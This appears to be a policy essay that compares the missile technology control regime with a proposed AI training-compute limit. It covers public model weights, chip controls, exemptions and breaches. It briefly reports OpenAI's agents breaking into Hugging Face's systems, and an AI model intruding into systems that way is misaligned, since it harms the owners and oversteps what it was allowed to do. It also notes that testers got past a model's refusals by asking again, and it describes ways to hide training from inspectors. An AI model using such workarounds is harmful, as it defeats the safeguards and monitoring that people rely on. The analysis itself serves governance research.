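Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012) estimates that more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry in the late 1970s, and that the number with active programmes had fallen significantly 25 years after the regime began. Spector mapped missile states in 2018. In 2021, Alberque and Wright counted the owners of cruise missiles, and Lewis's *Missile Proliferation* counted producers outside the regime.

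| What the writer counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Countries considering intercontinental missiles (Karp) | About 12 in the late 1980s | 4 in 2012 |
| States with weapons of mass destruction and missiles above the threshold (Spector) | None given | 10 in 2018 |
| Owners of cruise missiles (Alberque and Wright) | 3 states in 1987 | 23 states and one armed group in 2021 |
| Countries outside the regime able to make some ballistic or cruise missiles (Lewis) | None given | 9 in 2021 |

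The number fell from twelve to four, which Karp lists as Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. Several of the other eight might have lost interest without any outside pressure, because a government that is only considering an intercontinental missile has usually spent very little on it. Karp gives much of the credit for the fall to the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states, which made large missile forces harder to justify.

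Spector's ten countries are the nine nuclear-armed states and Syria, which had chemical weapons. He offers the map as evidence of success, because the great majority of countries have neither such weapons nor missiles above the threshold. But a list for 1987 on the same basis would probably have been about as long. It would have left out India and Pakistan, which did not yet have such missiles. It would have included Iraq, which had Scuds and was using chemical weapons against Iran, and which later came off the list because it lost a war.

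Spector also names a second group of countries that have powerful missiles but no weapons of mass destruction, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan and Yemen. He considers their missiles a smaller problem because the regime is meant to prevent the delivery of weapons of mass destruction. That is fair for South Korea but less so for Iran, whose nuclear programme was then under temporary limits.

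The figure of three cruise missile owners in 1987 can only refer to missiles for attacking targets on land. Argentina had already used French Exocets, which are anti-ship cruise missiles, against the British navy in 1982. Bowen cites an estimate by Dennis Gormley, an American specialist on cruise missiles, that by 1997 more than 70 countries had a total of over 75,000 anti-ship cruise missiles. Gormley thought many of these could hit targets on land if their owners added satellite navigation. On that view, cruise missiles had already spread widely when the regime began, and the partners had sold many of them.

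### A statistical study and a book

Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, followed 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 to see what made a country more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. The main influence was the number of bordering states that had them. A country was more likely to acquire its own as that number rose, though the relationship was not linear. International norms arising from the regime reduced the probability, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours with missiles.

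The study also found that anti-aircraft missiles made countries more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. Countries want weapons that can get through a rival's air defences, and those with good air defences of their own have less to fear from a rival's aircraft when they use their missiles. The regime's partners sold anti-aircraft missiles widely, so they may have increased demand for the ballistic missiles they were refusing to sell.

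Barkley's result is weak evidence that the regime worked. The data cover only ten years after 1987, which include the end of the Cold War, so it would be hard to separate the regime's influence statistically from everything else that changed. The data also end just before 1998, when Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all tested missiles with ranges above 1,000 km. Because the study looks at whether countries acquired missiles, it provides little evidence on whether the regime delayed them or made their missiles worse.

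The fullest account, political scientist Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation*, takes the countries in groups: Argentina, Brazil and South Africa; South Korea, Taiwan and the Arab states; Israel, India and Pakistan; and North Korea and Iran. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their military missiles, while Israel, India and Pakistan kept theirs. All six faced the same export rules, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. The three that kept their missiles had hostile neighbours and nuclear weapons they did not intend to give up.

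Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, argues that the regime may reduce a state's determination to build missiles for a time but can't prevent it from eventually succeeding. In the University of Cincinnati's *Q&A* (2005), he said that the North Korean and Iranian programmes were already far too advanced to be stopped by denying them technology. He wanted to supplement the regime with offers of space launches, regional missile-free zones, bans on flight tests and on intermediate-range missiles, and verification. He also gave qualified support to missile defences and pre-emptive strikes, which suggests he expected little from export controls alone.

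### Slower and more expensive

Bowen thinks the regime dramatically slowed the spread of missiles in its first decade by making them more expensive to acquire and politically damaging to pursue. They were more expensive because buyers could seldom import complete missiles, factories or expert help. Pursuing them was politically damaging because 29 countries had by then agreed that it was wrong.

The best evidence that the regime slowed the spread of missiles is what Bowen, following Karp, calls the "Scud barrier", the difficulty of moving beyond Scud technology. In 1997 Iran, Iraq and North Korea were still working mostly with technology from two old Soviet weapons, the Scud and the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile. Engineers can make a Scud fly farther by giving it a lighter warhead, longer tanks or several engines, but the result is heavy and inaccurate. Only Brazil, Israel and India had got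 past this stage, and all three had started early enough to receive Western help before the regime cut it off.

A disputed American intelligence estimate of the mid-1990s predicted that the regime would help keep new missile states from being able to reach the American mainland for 15 years. The estimate turned out to be right. North Korea first tested a missile with that sort of range in 2017, though its poverty and the famine of the 1990s would have slowed its programme anyway.

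North Korea seems to have used foreign technology to get past the Scud barrier. In October 2010 it displayed the Musudan, a missile apparently derived from a Soviet submarine missile, the R-27. Karp cites an analysis concluding that even its Scuds and medium-range Nodongs depended on Russian supplies and technology. If so, imports still mattered three decades after the programme began, and the regime's partners might have delayed North Korea longer by enforcing their own rules.

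Spector credits diplomacy based on the regime's rules with several other successes, some of them doubtful. He includes China's decision in 1992 not to send M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp says China supplied M-11s in 1992–93. Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic destroyed their Soviet-era missiles, which had little use and stood in the way of closer ties with the West. Libya promised in 2003 to eliminate its Scuds but still had some when Gaddafi fell in 2011. Taiwan's abandoned satellite launcher, Brazil's abandoned missiles and South Africa's rocket are better examples.

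Spector concedes that outside events helped in almost every case. He claims only that the regime gave diplomats a ready-made standard to insist on when a new government or a peace settlement gave them an opportunity. This fits the history of the Condor II well. Karp adds that delay was useful even where programmes survived, because it gave neighbouring countries time to adjust.

### States that got there anyway

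North Korea, Iran and Pakistan all acquired missiles far above the threshold. Each had a serious enemy and at least one supplier that ignored the regime. Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a report prepared for the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, which concluded that the regime had not achieved its core purpose of preventing the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction. Alberque and Wright likewise conclude that the regime has not substantially resolved the concerns that led to its creation. They say the regime can delay a determined state but can't stop one unless its members also use other rewards and punishments.

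Experts disagree about how much the regime still affects Iran. According to Karp, the Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin thought that by 2012 Iran's own industry was too advanced for export controls to stop it, and that imports only sped up its progress. But American diplomatic cables alleged that as late as 2010 Iran was receiving Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, through North Korea. If Iran was smuggling in such small parts, it presumably couldn't make them well enough itself.

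Sidhu goes further and argues that the regime may have strengthened some programmes. Indian officials justified developing their own missile components partly as protection against foreign embargoes. Sidhu also interprets a series of missile tests after 1987 by Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea as partly a reaction to the regime. The Indian statements are good evidence that denial helped officials to defend their budgets. The tests are weaker evidence, because a country can't develop a missile in a year or two, and most of these programmes were well under way by 1987.

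Cruise missiles are the regime's clearest failure. The rules covered them from the beginning, and the end of the Cold War should have reduced demand for them as it did for ballistic missiles. Yet they spread while long-range ballistic programmes declined. Karp argues that this happened because the technology became simpler and had much in common with ordinary aircraft, armed forces found new uses for it, and leading members made cruise missiles respectable by using them, beginning with the Gulf War. This suggests that the regime restrained ballistic missiles partly because its members agreed that others shouldn't have them.

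The partners had a chance to control cruise missiles better. Bowen reports a proposal by Gormley and Scott McMahon to concentrate on the technologies that separate an advanced cruise missile from a crude one, chiefly stealth and advanced engines. At the time, almost no countries outside the regime made these technologies. Bowen doubted that the partners would agree to the proposal until cruise missiles threatened more of them directly. By 2021, according to Alberque and Wright, many more countries could make miniature turbofan engines.

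### Did denial create new producers?

Critics, including Smith in 2001, have long argued that refusing sales brings new sellers into the market. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* claimed that the regime had restrained Western companies so well that stricter enforcement would mainly increase the profits of sellers in Russia, North Korea and China. Sidhu likewise says that states that continued their programmes despite the regime became a "second tier" of suppliers.

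North Korea fits this argument only partly. It obtained Scuds from Egypt around 1980, years before the regime began, and would probably have sold copies to Iran and Syria anyway. The regime removed some of its competitors, which must have helped. But Karp cites an analysis by Joshua Pollack, who found that North Korea's missile exports had fallen dramatically since the early 1990s, mostly because there were fewer buyers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that denial had created a growing market for North Korea's missiles. Since then, Russia has become a customer because it needed missiles for its war in Ukraine.

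Sidhu writes that South Korea and Taiwan gave up ballistic missile programmes and then developed sophisticated cruise missiles. South Korea had a particular incentive to do so because its guidelines with the United States limited ballistic missiles much more tightly than cruise missiles. It is now a substantial arms exporter, and in 2022 it agreed to sell Poland rocket launchers that can fire ballistic missiles with a range of about 290 km. The restrictions probably influenced what South Korea built first, but as a rich industrial country with a hostile neighbour, it would very likely have developed a missile industry without them.

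Türkiye is the usual example for drones. It tried for years to get armed American drones, failed, and built its own, which it now sells to dozens of countries. American reluctance clearly encouraged Turkish manufacturers. However, Türkiye had been a partner in the regime since 1997, much of the opposition in Congress was about Turkish foreign policy, and the Bayraktar TB2 drone is too small for Category I. The case is better evidence that American refusals helped create a competitor than that the regime did.

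### The conditions that helped, and how they have changed

The regime worked best when there were few suppliers. Bowen writes that around 1980, countries developing their own missiles relied on parts and knowledge from France, Italy, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Five of those six helped found the regime, so a buyer like Argentina had few alternatives once they enforced the rules. Alberque and Wright report that many more countries can now make solid propellants, precision guidance systems and heat-resistant materials for re-entry vehicles. Some armed groups have also acquired such capabilities. Iran and North Korea now export missiles, and China, the main remaining supplier of parts, has never joined the regime.

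The regime also needed its suppliers to agree that missiles were dangerous, and Bowen blames their initial disagreement for much of the trouble in its first two and a half years. Opinion changed after Iraq fired Scuds at Israel and at American forces in 1991, and the partners soon added members and extended the rules to chemical and biological weapons. Even so, the Arms Control Association cites a 2002 American audit which found that 65 per cent of members were not reporting their refusals on time, and the no-undercut rule can't work properly without prompt reports.

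Agreement on restricting missile sales was widest after 2006, when the UN Security Council began using the regime's Annex to define what no country could sell to North Korea or Iran. That agreement has since broken down. Russia buys North Korean missiles, and in September 2025 it joined China in refusing to recognise the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The United States and several allies now think friendly countries need more long-range conventional missiles.

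Export controls also work only when buyers need imports. The embargo nearly halted work on Brazil's launcher because Brazil couldn't make the most difficult parts. Buyers still have to import some advanced components, such as the best small jet engines. But Karp observes that better electronics and manufacturing make long-range missiles simpler and cheaper to develop every year, and makers of simple attack drones can buy many of their parts from civilian suppliers.

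Finally, the regime had most influence over governments that wanted something else from its members. Argentina and South Africa wanted loans, trade and better relations with the West, while Egypt depended on American aid. Karp says that the regime can slow but not halt countries with no interest in joining international society, and North Korea is the obvious example. Countries that do want loans and trade now depend less on the regime's members, because China can offer both. The members would therefore find it harder today to persuade a government in Argentina's 1990 position.

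## What would a state give up if capable AI models are already public?

Argentina gave up the Condor II after its European suppliers stopped delivering. A government considering a training limit today is less vulnerable to a supply cut-off. Its companies can already download, for free, AI models trained with several times the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, and nobody can take those copies back. A state that signed such an agreement would therefore lose little at first, but its losses would grow as other countries stopped producing better models for it to download or rent.

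### How the missile regime treats published knowledge

Anyone can learn rocket engineering from textbooks, so the regime's founders had to decide what to do about knowledge that was already public. The MTCR Annex controls "technology", which it defines as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This covers technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. But a note exempts anything "in the public domain", meaning available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so a publisher can sell a textbook on rocket engines to anyone.

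The same note exempts basic scientific research, which the Annex defines as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, with no specific practical goal. A study of how flames spread would qualify, while tests of an injector for a particular engine probably would not. The Annex also exempts general-purpose software that anyone can buy in a shop or online and install without much help. The MTCR kept these notes in its 2024 Annex.

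These exemptions still leave a lot under control. An Italian engineer can send a buyer a published paper on solid propellant, but needs a licence to spend a month teaching the buyer's staff to make the propellant, because the Annex treats instruction and working knowledge as technical assistance. If the Italian government approves the sale of a test rig, the approval also covers information, but only the minimum the buyer needs to install, run and repair the rig. The manufacturer may later send software fixes for the rig, as long as they don't improve its performance.

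The partners could exempt published knowledge with little risk because a buyer who has read all of it still needs engines, strong casings, a factory and people who have done the work before. Brazil had a space programme and trained engineers, but it still had to send its rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment.

### Why published weights are different

Model weights are a finished product, so anyone who downloads them and has the chips to run them can use the model without a factory or foreign adviser. The January 2025 US rule on exporting model weights exempted open-weight models, much as the missile regime exempts textbooks, except that open-weight models are working systems.

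*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes what a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights. It can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban a user, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Before release, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

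Governments have tried to control something copyable before. From the 1970s, American officials treated encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, as a munition and restricted exports of strong versions. According to Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), the policy very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users, possibly the ones officials worried about most, still got hold of it. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Some standards also included deliberately weak "export-grade" options, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023. A 1996 National Academies report criticized the controls, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years. Vermeer concludes that physical assets are far easier to govern than non-physical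 ones.

New AI models would in one respect be easier to control than encryption was, because reproducing a large model from published papers takes a great many chips, while a good programmer can write encryption software from published mathematics on an ordinary computer. The table compares what the regime controls with the nearest equivalents in AI.

| In the missile regime | Nearest equivalent in AI | Can governments still control it? |
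|---|---|---|
| Complete rockets | Trained weights | Only if nobody has published or stolen them |
| Factories | Data centres with large numbers of AI chips | Mostly, while few companies make the chips |
| Unpublished designs | Unpublished training methods and data | Partly, because staff change jobs and publish |
| Teaching and advice | Teaching and advice | Partly |
| Published knowledge, which is exempt | Published weights, code and papers | No |

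Chip controls are the strongest of these measures, though Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites widespread smuggling, and companies such as DeepSeek that have built competitive models with fewer chips, as reasons to doubt that they will remain so. Chip controls also limit training much more effectively than use. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack on a company network cost an estimated $46 with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight model, and about $85 with closed models from Anthropic.

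### How far behind are the public models?

Public AI models are several months behind the closed ones that companies keep on their own computers. If the public models were as good, a state could replace anything it gave up under a training limit by downloading one.

The most general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's strongest model was not significantly better. This means that the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of random resamples of the test scores. The average gap was four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

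For example, its score for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, was 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025 (149.7), but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later (153.5). By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6, the best public model, was therefore at least five months behind when it came out.

AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. It also tested them on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI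 gives the second comparison less weight because it rests on a few simulated networks, which also had no active defenders.

Newer figures are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber ability in October 2026, when the best public model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Published | What was tested | Gap |
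|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, models from April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
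| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap is probably towards the longer end. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and that companies don't always release their strongest closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open models during private tests, which can make the models perform worse. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even if the true gap were a year, public models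 would be far stronger than any closed model from when governments wrote their first compute thresholds.

### What a state would keep

The draft agreement would still let a state train its own models with up to 10^24 FLOP. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model trained with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, scored 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 121.8 scored by the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer using today's methods would do better, since training efficiency has improved, but would find it hard to match Kimi K2.6.

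The state would keep Kimi K2.6 as well, since the draft leaves existing models in use and lets people adapt them. Public models may be worth more to most governments than the right to train. According to AISI, a government can run one on its own computers without sending data elsewhere, adapt it to particular tasks, and rely on it for years because the developer can't alter or retire it. Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

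A state could also pay for access to other countries' closed models, which is the closest counterpart to buying a satellite launch. Access to a model is easier to sell than a launch, because one model can serve many countries at once and the seller doesn't hand over the technology.

As with launches, though, the supplier can stop selling. A Chatham House article advises US allies and other middle powers to be wary of depending on AI systems they don't control, and attributes the growth of national AI projects to this worry. Yet the same article suggests that the United States and its partners should control who can use frontier models through the cloud, for what purposes, and how much. The proposal is aimed at adversaries, but a country could be reclassified as one. A state that lost access to a closed model could still use a public one perhaps half a year behind, and a training limit would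 keep that gap from widening much. A launch customer whose supplier withdraws has to find another rocket, so in this respect a state that accepted a training limit would be better off than Brazil was in the 1980s.

### What it would lose

The comparison with satellite launches does not hold for technical progress. After refusing Brazil a rocket, the missile regime's partners kept improving their own, and a Brazilian satellite could fly on the newest. Under a universal training limit, nobody would build the next generation of models, so nobody could sell access to it. Buying access to existing models would make up for the inequality between states, but it could not replace the medical, scientific or economic benefits of models that nobody was allowed to train.

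A training limit would affect poorer countries through the supply of free models. DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest public models at the end of 2024, scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index. Sixteen months later Kimi K2.6, also free, scored 18.5 points higher. In 2026 the best closed models led the best open ones by an average of only 8 points. If a limit had frozen public models at the end of 2024, a country without an AI industry would have lost more than twice as much on this index as it lost by having no access to closed models.

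That supply was never guaranteed, because a foreign company decides whether to publish each model. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Z.ai later published them, but the company or the Chinese government could have decided not to. A government that counts future free models as a loss from a training limit should consider that companies might have stopped publishing them anyway.

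A state would also lose the option of becoming independent in AI. Most countries would be giving up something they might have done later, like the states that the missile regime kept from building rockets. India valued that option enough to defy the regime for more than two decades. A government with a promising national AI company may feel the same way, and the limit would be harder on it than on a government that had never planned to train a large model.

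How much military power a state would give up depends on its rivals. A training limit would leave every country with its existing models, including dangerous ones. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 took public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. The United States and China would give up more than other states because they are more likely to build the next generation of models. A middle-sized state that expected to fall further behind them might gain from a limit, because its rivals would have to stop too.

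### A state with 2,000 chips

The government of an imaginary country of about 20 million people has bought 2,000 H100s to train a model that handles its own language and law, and is deciding whether to sign the draft agreement. As in the earlier calculation, each chip is assumed to complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $1.80 an hour. The whole cluster then completes 8 × 10^17 operations a second. The table shows how long it would need to repeat some existing training runs, based on Epoch AI's estimates of their compute.

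| Training run | FLOP | Time on 2,000 chips | Cost of the run | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B (United Arab Emirates, 2023) | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.5 days | $0.3 million | Legal with approval |
| Largest run allowed | 10^24 | 14.5 days | $1.25 million | Legal with approval |
| Mixtral 8x22B (France, 2024) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 33 days | $2.9 million | Forbidden |
| Kimi K2.5 (China, 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 84 days | $7.3 million | Forbidden |
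| GPT-5 (United States, 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years | $83 million | Forbidden |
| Grok 4 (United States, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 20 years | $625 million | Forbidden |

The figures for Mixtral, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the costs leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run. Still, they show how much this country would give up under the limit. Without it, the government could spend three months training a model about the size of Kimi K2.5, or six times the cap, though it could not approach the American frontier either way.

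It also doesn't need to, because it can download a better starting model than it could build. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 145.8 on the index, compared with 103.5 for Falcon-40B. The model has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion of them for each token. Suppose the government collects ten billion tokens of laws, court decisions, schoolbooks and newspapers. At six operations per parameter per token, training the model on this collection once would take 6 × 22 billion × 10 billion operations, or about 1.3 × 10^21, which the cluster would finish in under half an hour.

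This is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires approval. The government could train on its whole collection seven times before it needed approval, and about 75 times before it reached the 10^23 cap on adapting older models. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, since the model has to produce many answers for each one that teaches it something. But the draft would hardly limit training a model to know the national language and law.

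This country would mainly give up the chance to develop and keep people who know how to train large models from scratch. It would also have to let foreign inspectors into its data centre and accept that its chosen starting model would never have a much better successor. A government with 50,000 chips and an ambitious AI company would give up considerably more, because it could repeat GPT-5's estimated training run in about 38 days.

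### Could an agreement exempt civilian training?

A space launcher differs from a missile at least in what it carries, but a general-purpose AI model has no separate weapon component that could be removed. The same training that teaches it to find mistakes in a program also teaches it to find weaknesses that an attacker could use.

According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities" and said that it had only done more post-training on the previous model. If an agreement had exempted runs "for civilian purposes", a developer could have honestly declared a run to build a better programming assistant and still produced a model that was better at hacking.

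An exemption based on data would be easier to enforce, at least for some of the narrow uses the draft mentions, such as self-driving cars. Suppose a car company wants to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on video from its cars. The exemption could require the company to train only on road video and sensor readings, which are unlikely to make a model good at hacking. Inspectors could check samples of the data before and during training.

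The same approach works for a medical model that finds tumours in scans, but not for much else in medicine. An assistant that reads doctors' notes has to process ordinary language, so it is a general model used in medicine. A model that designs proteins is trained on biological data, and President Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for such models. Exemptions could therefore cover a few narrow kinds of AI, but not the general models that account for most of the expected economic value. Governments have roughly three choices for those general models.

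States could refuse any exemption, as the regime's founders tried to do with launchers. This would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors would only have to count operations, but states would also give up the most under it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that a limit set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". The history of launchers suggests that the rule would not stay so strict, since the United States began to make exceptions for friendly governments within six years of the regime's announcement. General AI models have many more civilian uses than launchers, so companies and governments would push harder for exceptions.

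Another possibility is to license larger runs. Belfield describes how this could grow out of existing rules. A company would first tell its government about a planned run, then submit a structured argument that it was acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, its security and the planned tests. Eventually regulators would have to approve the run in advance, as they do for some dangerous biological experiments and for rocket launches. They could check for unreported runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy training would answer late, and the regulator would learn only whether the chip was in use.

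Belfield designed this system to make frontier training safer, and it would work less well as an exception to a ban. Regulators would have to judge a model's abilities before it existed, and the draft limits compute to avoid that problem. If a run produced a dangerous model, somebody could copy the weights before an inspector noticed. Licences would tend to go to countries that already had the companies and chips, and other states would complain of a cartel, as India and Pakistan did over missiles. Each exception would also set a precedent, as each drone exception did.

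Finally, governments could do the largest training runs together. Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow as it succeeded and gradually absorb competing projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He thinks such a project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than separate efforts by large companies or single states. The partnership would resemble the European Space Agency, whose members shared rocket technology that they withheld from Brazil.

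A shared facility would be the only one of these arrangements to give states something in return for stopping, because all members could use the models it produced. It would also be the hardest to set up. Belfield estimates that a frontier data centre in 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A US-led project would not reassure China, and whichever country hosted the computers could seize them. The facility would also be a single, very valuable target for thieves. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. And if a large enough run might produce a superintelligence nobody can control, doing the run at an international facility would not make it safer.

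Narrow exemptions based on data, with no exemption for general models, look like the most workable of these choices for a new agreement. Inspectors could check them, and they would cover some of the most valuable medical and industrial uses. They would not satisfy a government that wanted the next general model for its own economy. A shared facility might be the only offer that would satisfy such a government.

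### Models that do not exist yet

Nobody can recall published models, but a training limit could still make it harder to build more capable ones. Similarly, in 1987 the missile regime's partners could not take back the Scuds that Moscow had already sold, but they could make it harder for the owners to build better missiles.

A training limit would work on the same principle, by restricting models that nobody has trained yet. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It cautions that its gap of four to seven months between closed and public models doesn't predict whether public models will repeat those jumps. AISI says defenders can use that gap to fix weaknesses with the strongest closed models before attackers get similar tools. If large training runs stopped, defenders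 would have much longer. They would also need a separate rule on publication, because a training limit would not stop a company from releasing the weights of a closed model it had already trained.

Negotiations would use up much of this advantage. Suppose governments began talks in October 2026 and brought a limit into force a year later, while companies carried on as before. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, the public models of October 2027 would match the closed models of March to June 2027, which would be stronger than anything available when the talks began. The agreement could no longer keep the closed models of 2026 out of public hands. It could only stop the generation after the one developers had finished by then, and only if they had not started it early.

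Post-training is the other difficulty. A Scud's owner needed new engines to extend its range much, and the regime could keep him from getting them. Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 without training a new base model, and it needed only about two months. The draft's cap would have prevented this if it took more than 10^23 FLOP. If it took less, developers with the few hundred chips that a university or medium-sized company can afford could keep improving the existing public models for some time after large training runs had stopped.

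## What would defection from an AI training limit look like, and who could stop it?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires anyone with more than sixteen H100s to keep them in a monitored data centre. A developer that kept improving public models on a few hundred chips of its own outside such a centre would break the agreement, even if every run was small, and outsiders might well not notice. Governments and companies got round the missile regime by disputing the numbers, disguising the goods or reinterpreting the text, and some suppliers had never accepted the rules. All of these have counterparts in AI.

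### Missile breaches and their AI counterparts

China and the United States argued for years over how to measure the M-11's range. Under the draft, the most likely argument would be over where one training run ends and the next begins, because the caps apply to each run and the definitions do not say whether successive runs on the same model count together. If a developer post-trained DeepSeek's V3 ten times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, each run would be below the post-training cap of 10^23, but together they would use almost a third as much compute as the original training. The developer could truthfully say that it had never exceeded the limit. Inspectors would still be in a stronger position than the American diplomats were, because they must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and could refuse the fifth run without proving a breach.

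*Proving the Negative*, an essay by the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University (Daley, 2026), distinguishes two forms of disguise, hiding a cluster and splitting a training run among several companies or countries. Inspectors have to find a hidden cluster, but with a split run they may know about every cluster involved and still not realise that all of them are training one model.

A developer could also claim that its chips were only running existing models for customers, much as Argentina called the Condor a satellite launcher. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so inspectors could require slow cables between the developer's chips. This would stop working if somebody found a good way to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft bans research into training outside monitored sites.

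A leading state might rewrite the rule for its friends, as the United States did with drones. This would be harder under the draft than in the missile regime, where each partner judges its own exports. A technical body would grant exceptions, and the United States and China, initially the only members of the Executive Council above it, could each veto them. Washington therefore could not exempt an allied company alone, but the two governments could trade exceptions, and no other government would have a vote. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sites that matter to national security, with less physical access for foreigners. The United States and China probably have the most computing power in such sites, so they would benefit most.

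Finally, a state that had never signed could train openly, as North Korea tested missiles. The draft's members would by default block any sale of AI chips to such a state, but an embargo works slowly against a country that has already bought chips, because they last a few years.

### How visible is a breach?

Engineers have to fly a missile before they can trust it, and a flight is hard to hide. Satellites detect the heat of the exhaust, radars track the missile, and Japan and South Korea usually announce within hours how far and how high a North Korean missile flew. Foreign engineers can then estimate what it could carry and how far. The 1991 START treaty also required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during tests.

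The tests revealed what a buyer had, however, while the regime's rules covered what a seller shipped, which was much harder to see. In 1993 American officials could not satisfy themselves that China had delivered complete M-11s. Everyone could see Pakistan and Iran test new missiles in 1998, but by then the partners had lost their chance to stop the sales.

AI has no equivalent of a missile flight test, because a developer can train a model and test it in the same building. If the developer releases the model, outsiders can measure its abilities but can only guess how many operations its training used. A surprisingly good model might come from an illegal run or from a legal one that used better methods. A government that wanted the model for its intelligence agencies would not release it.

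The data centre is easier to see, at least if it is large. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a cluster of 100,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The table lists these judgements with the time each cluster would need. The times are based on the draft's assumption that chips run 8-bit calculations at half their top speed, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier calculations.

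| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | Time to repeat GPT-5's estimated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years | 132 years |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 117 days | 21 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 77 days |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 8 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 1.4 megawatts, roughly what a medium-sized factory uses, and could break the limit in less than two weeks. The owner would gain little at first, because anyone can already download stronger models than a run of 10^24 FLOP normally produces. To train something like GPT-5, the owner would have to keep the cluster secret for two years, and an employee might reveal it in that time. Better training methods shorten that period. If efficiency tripled, the same chips could match GPT-5 in about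 eight months.

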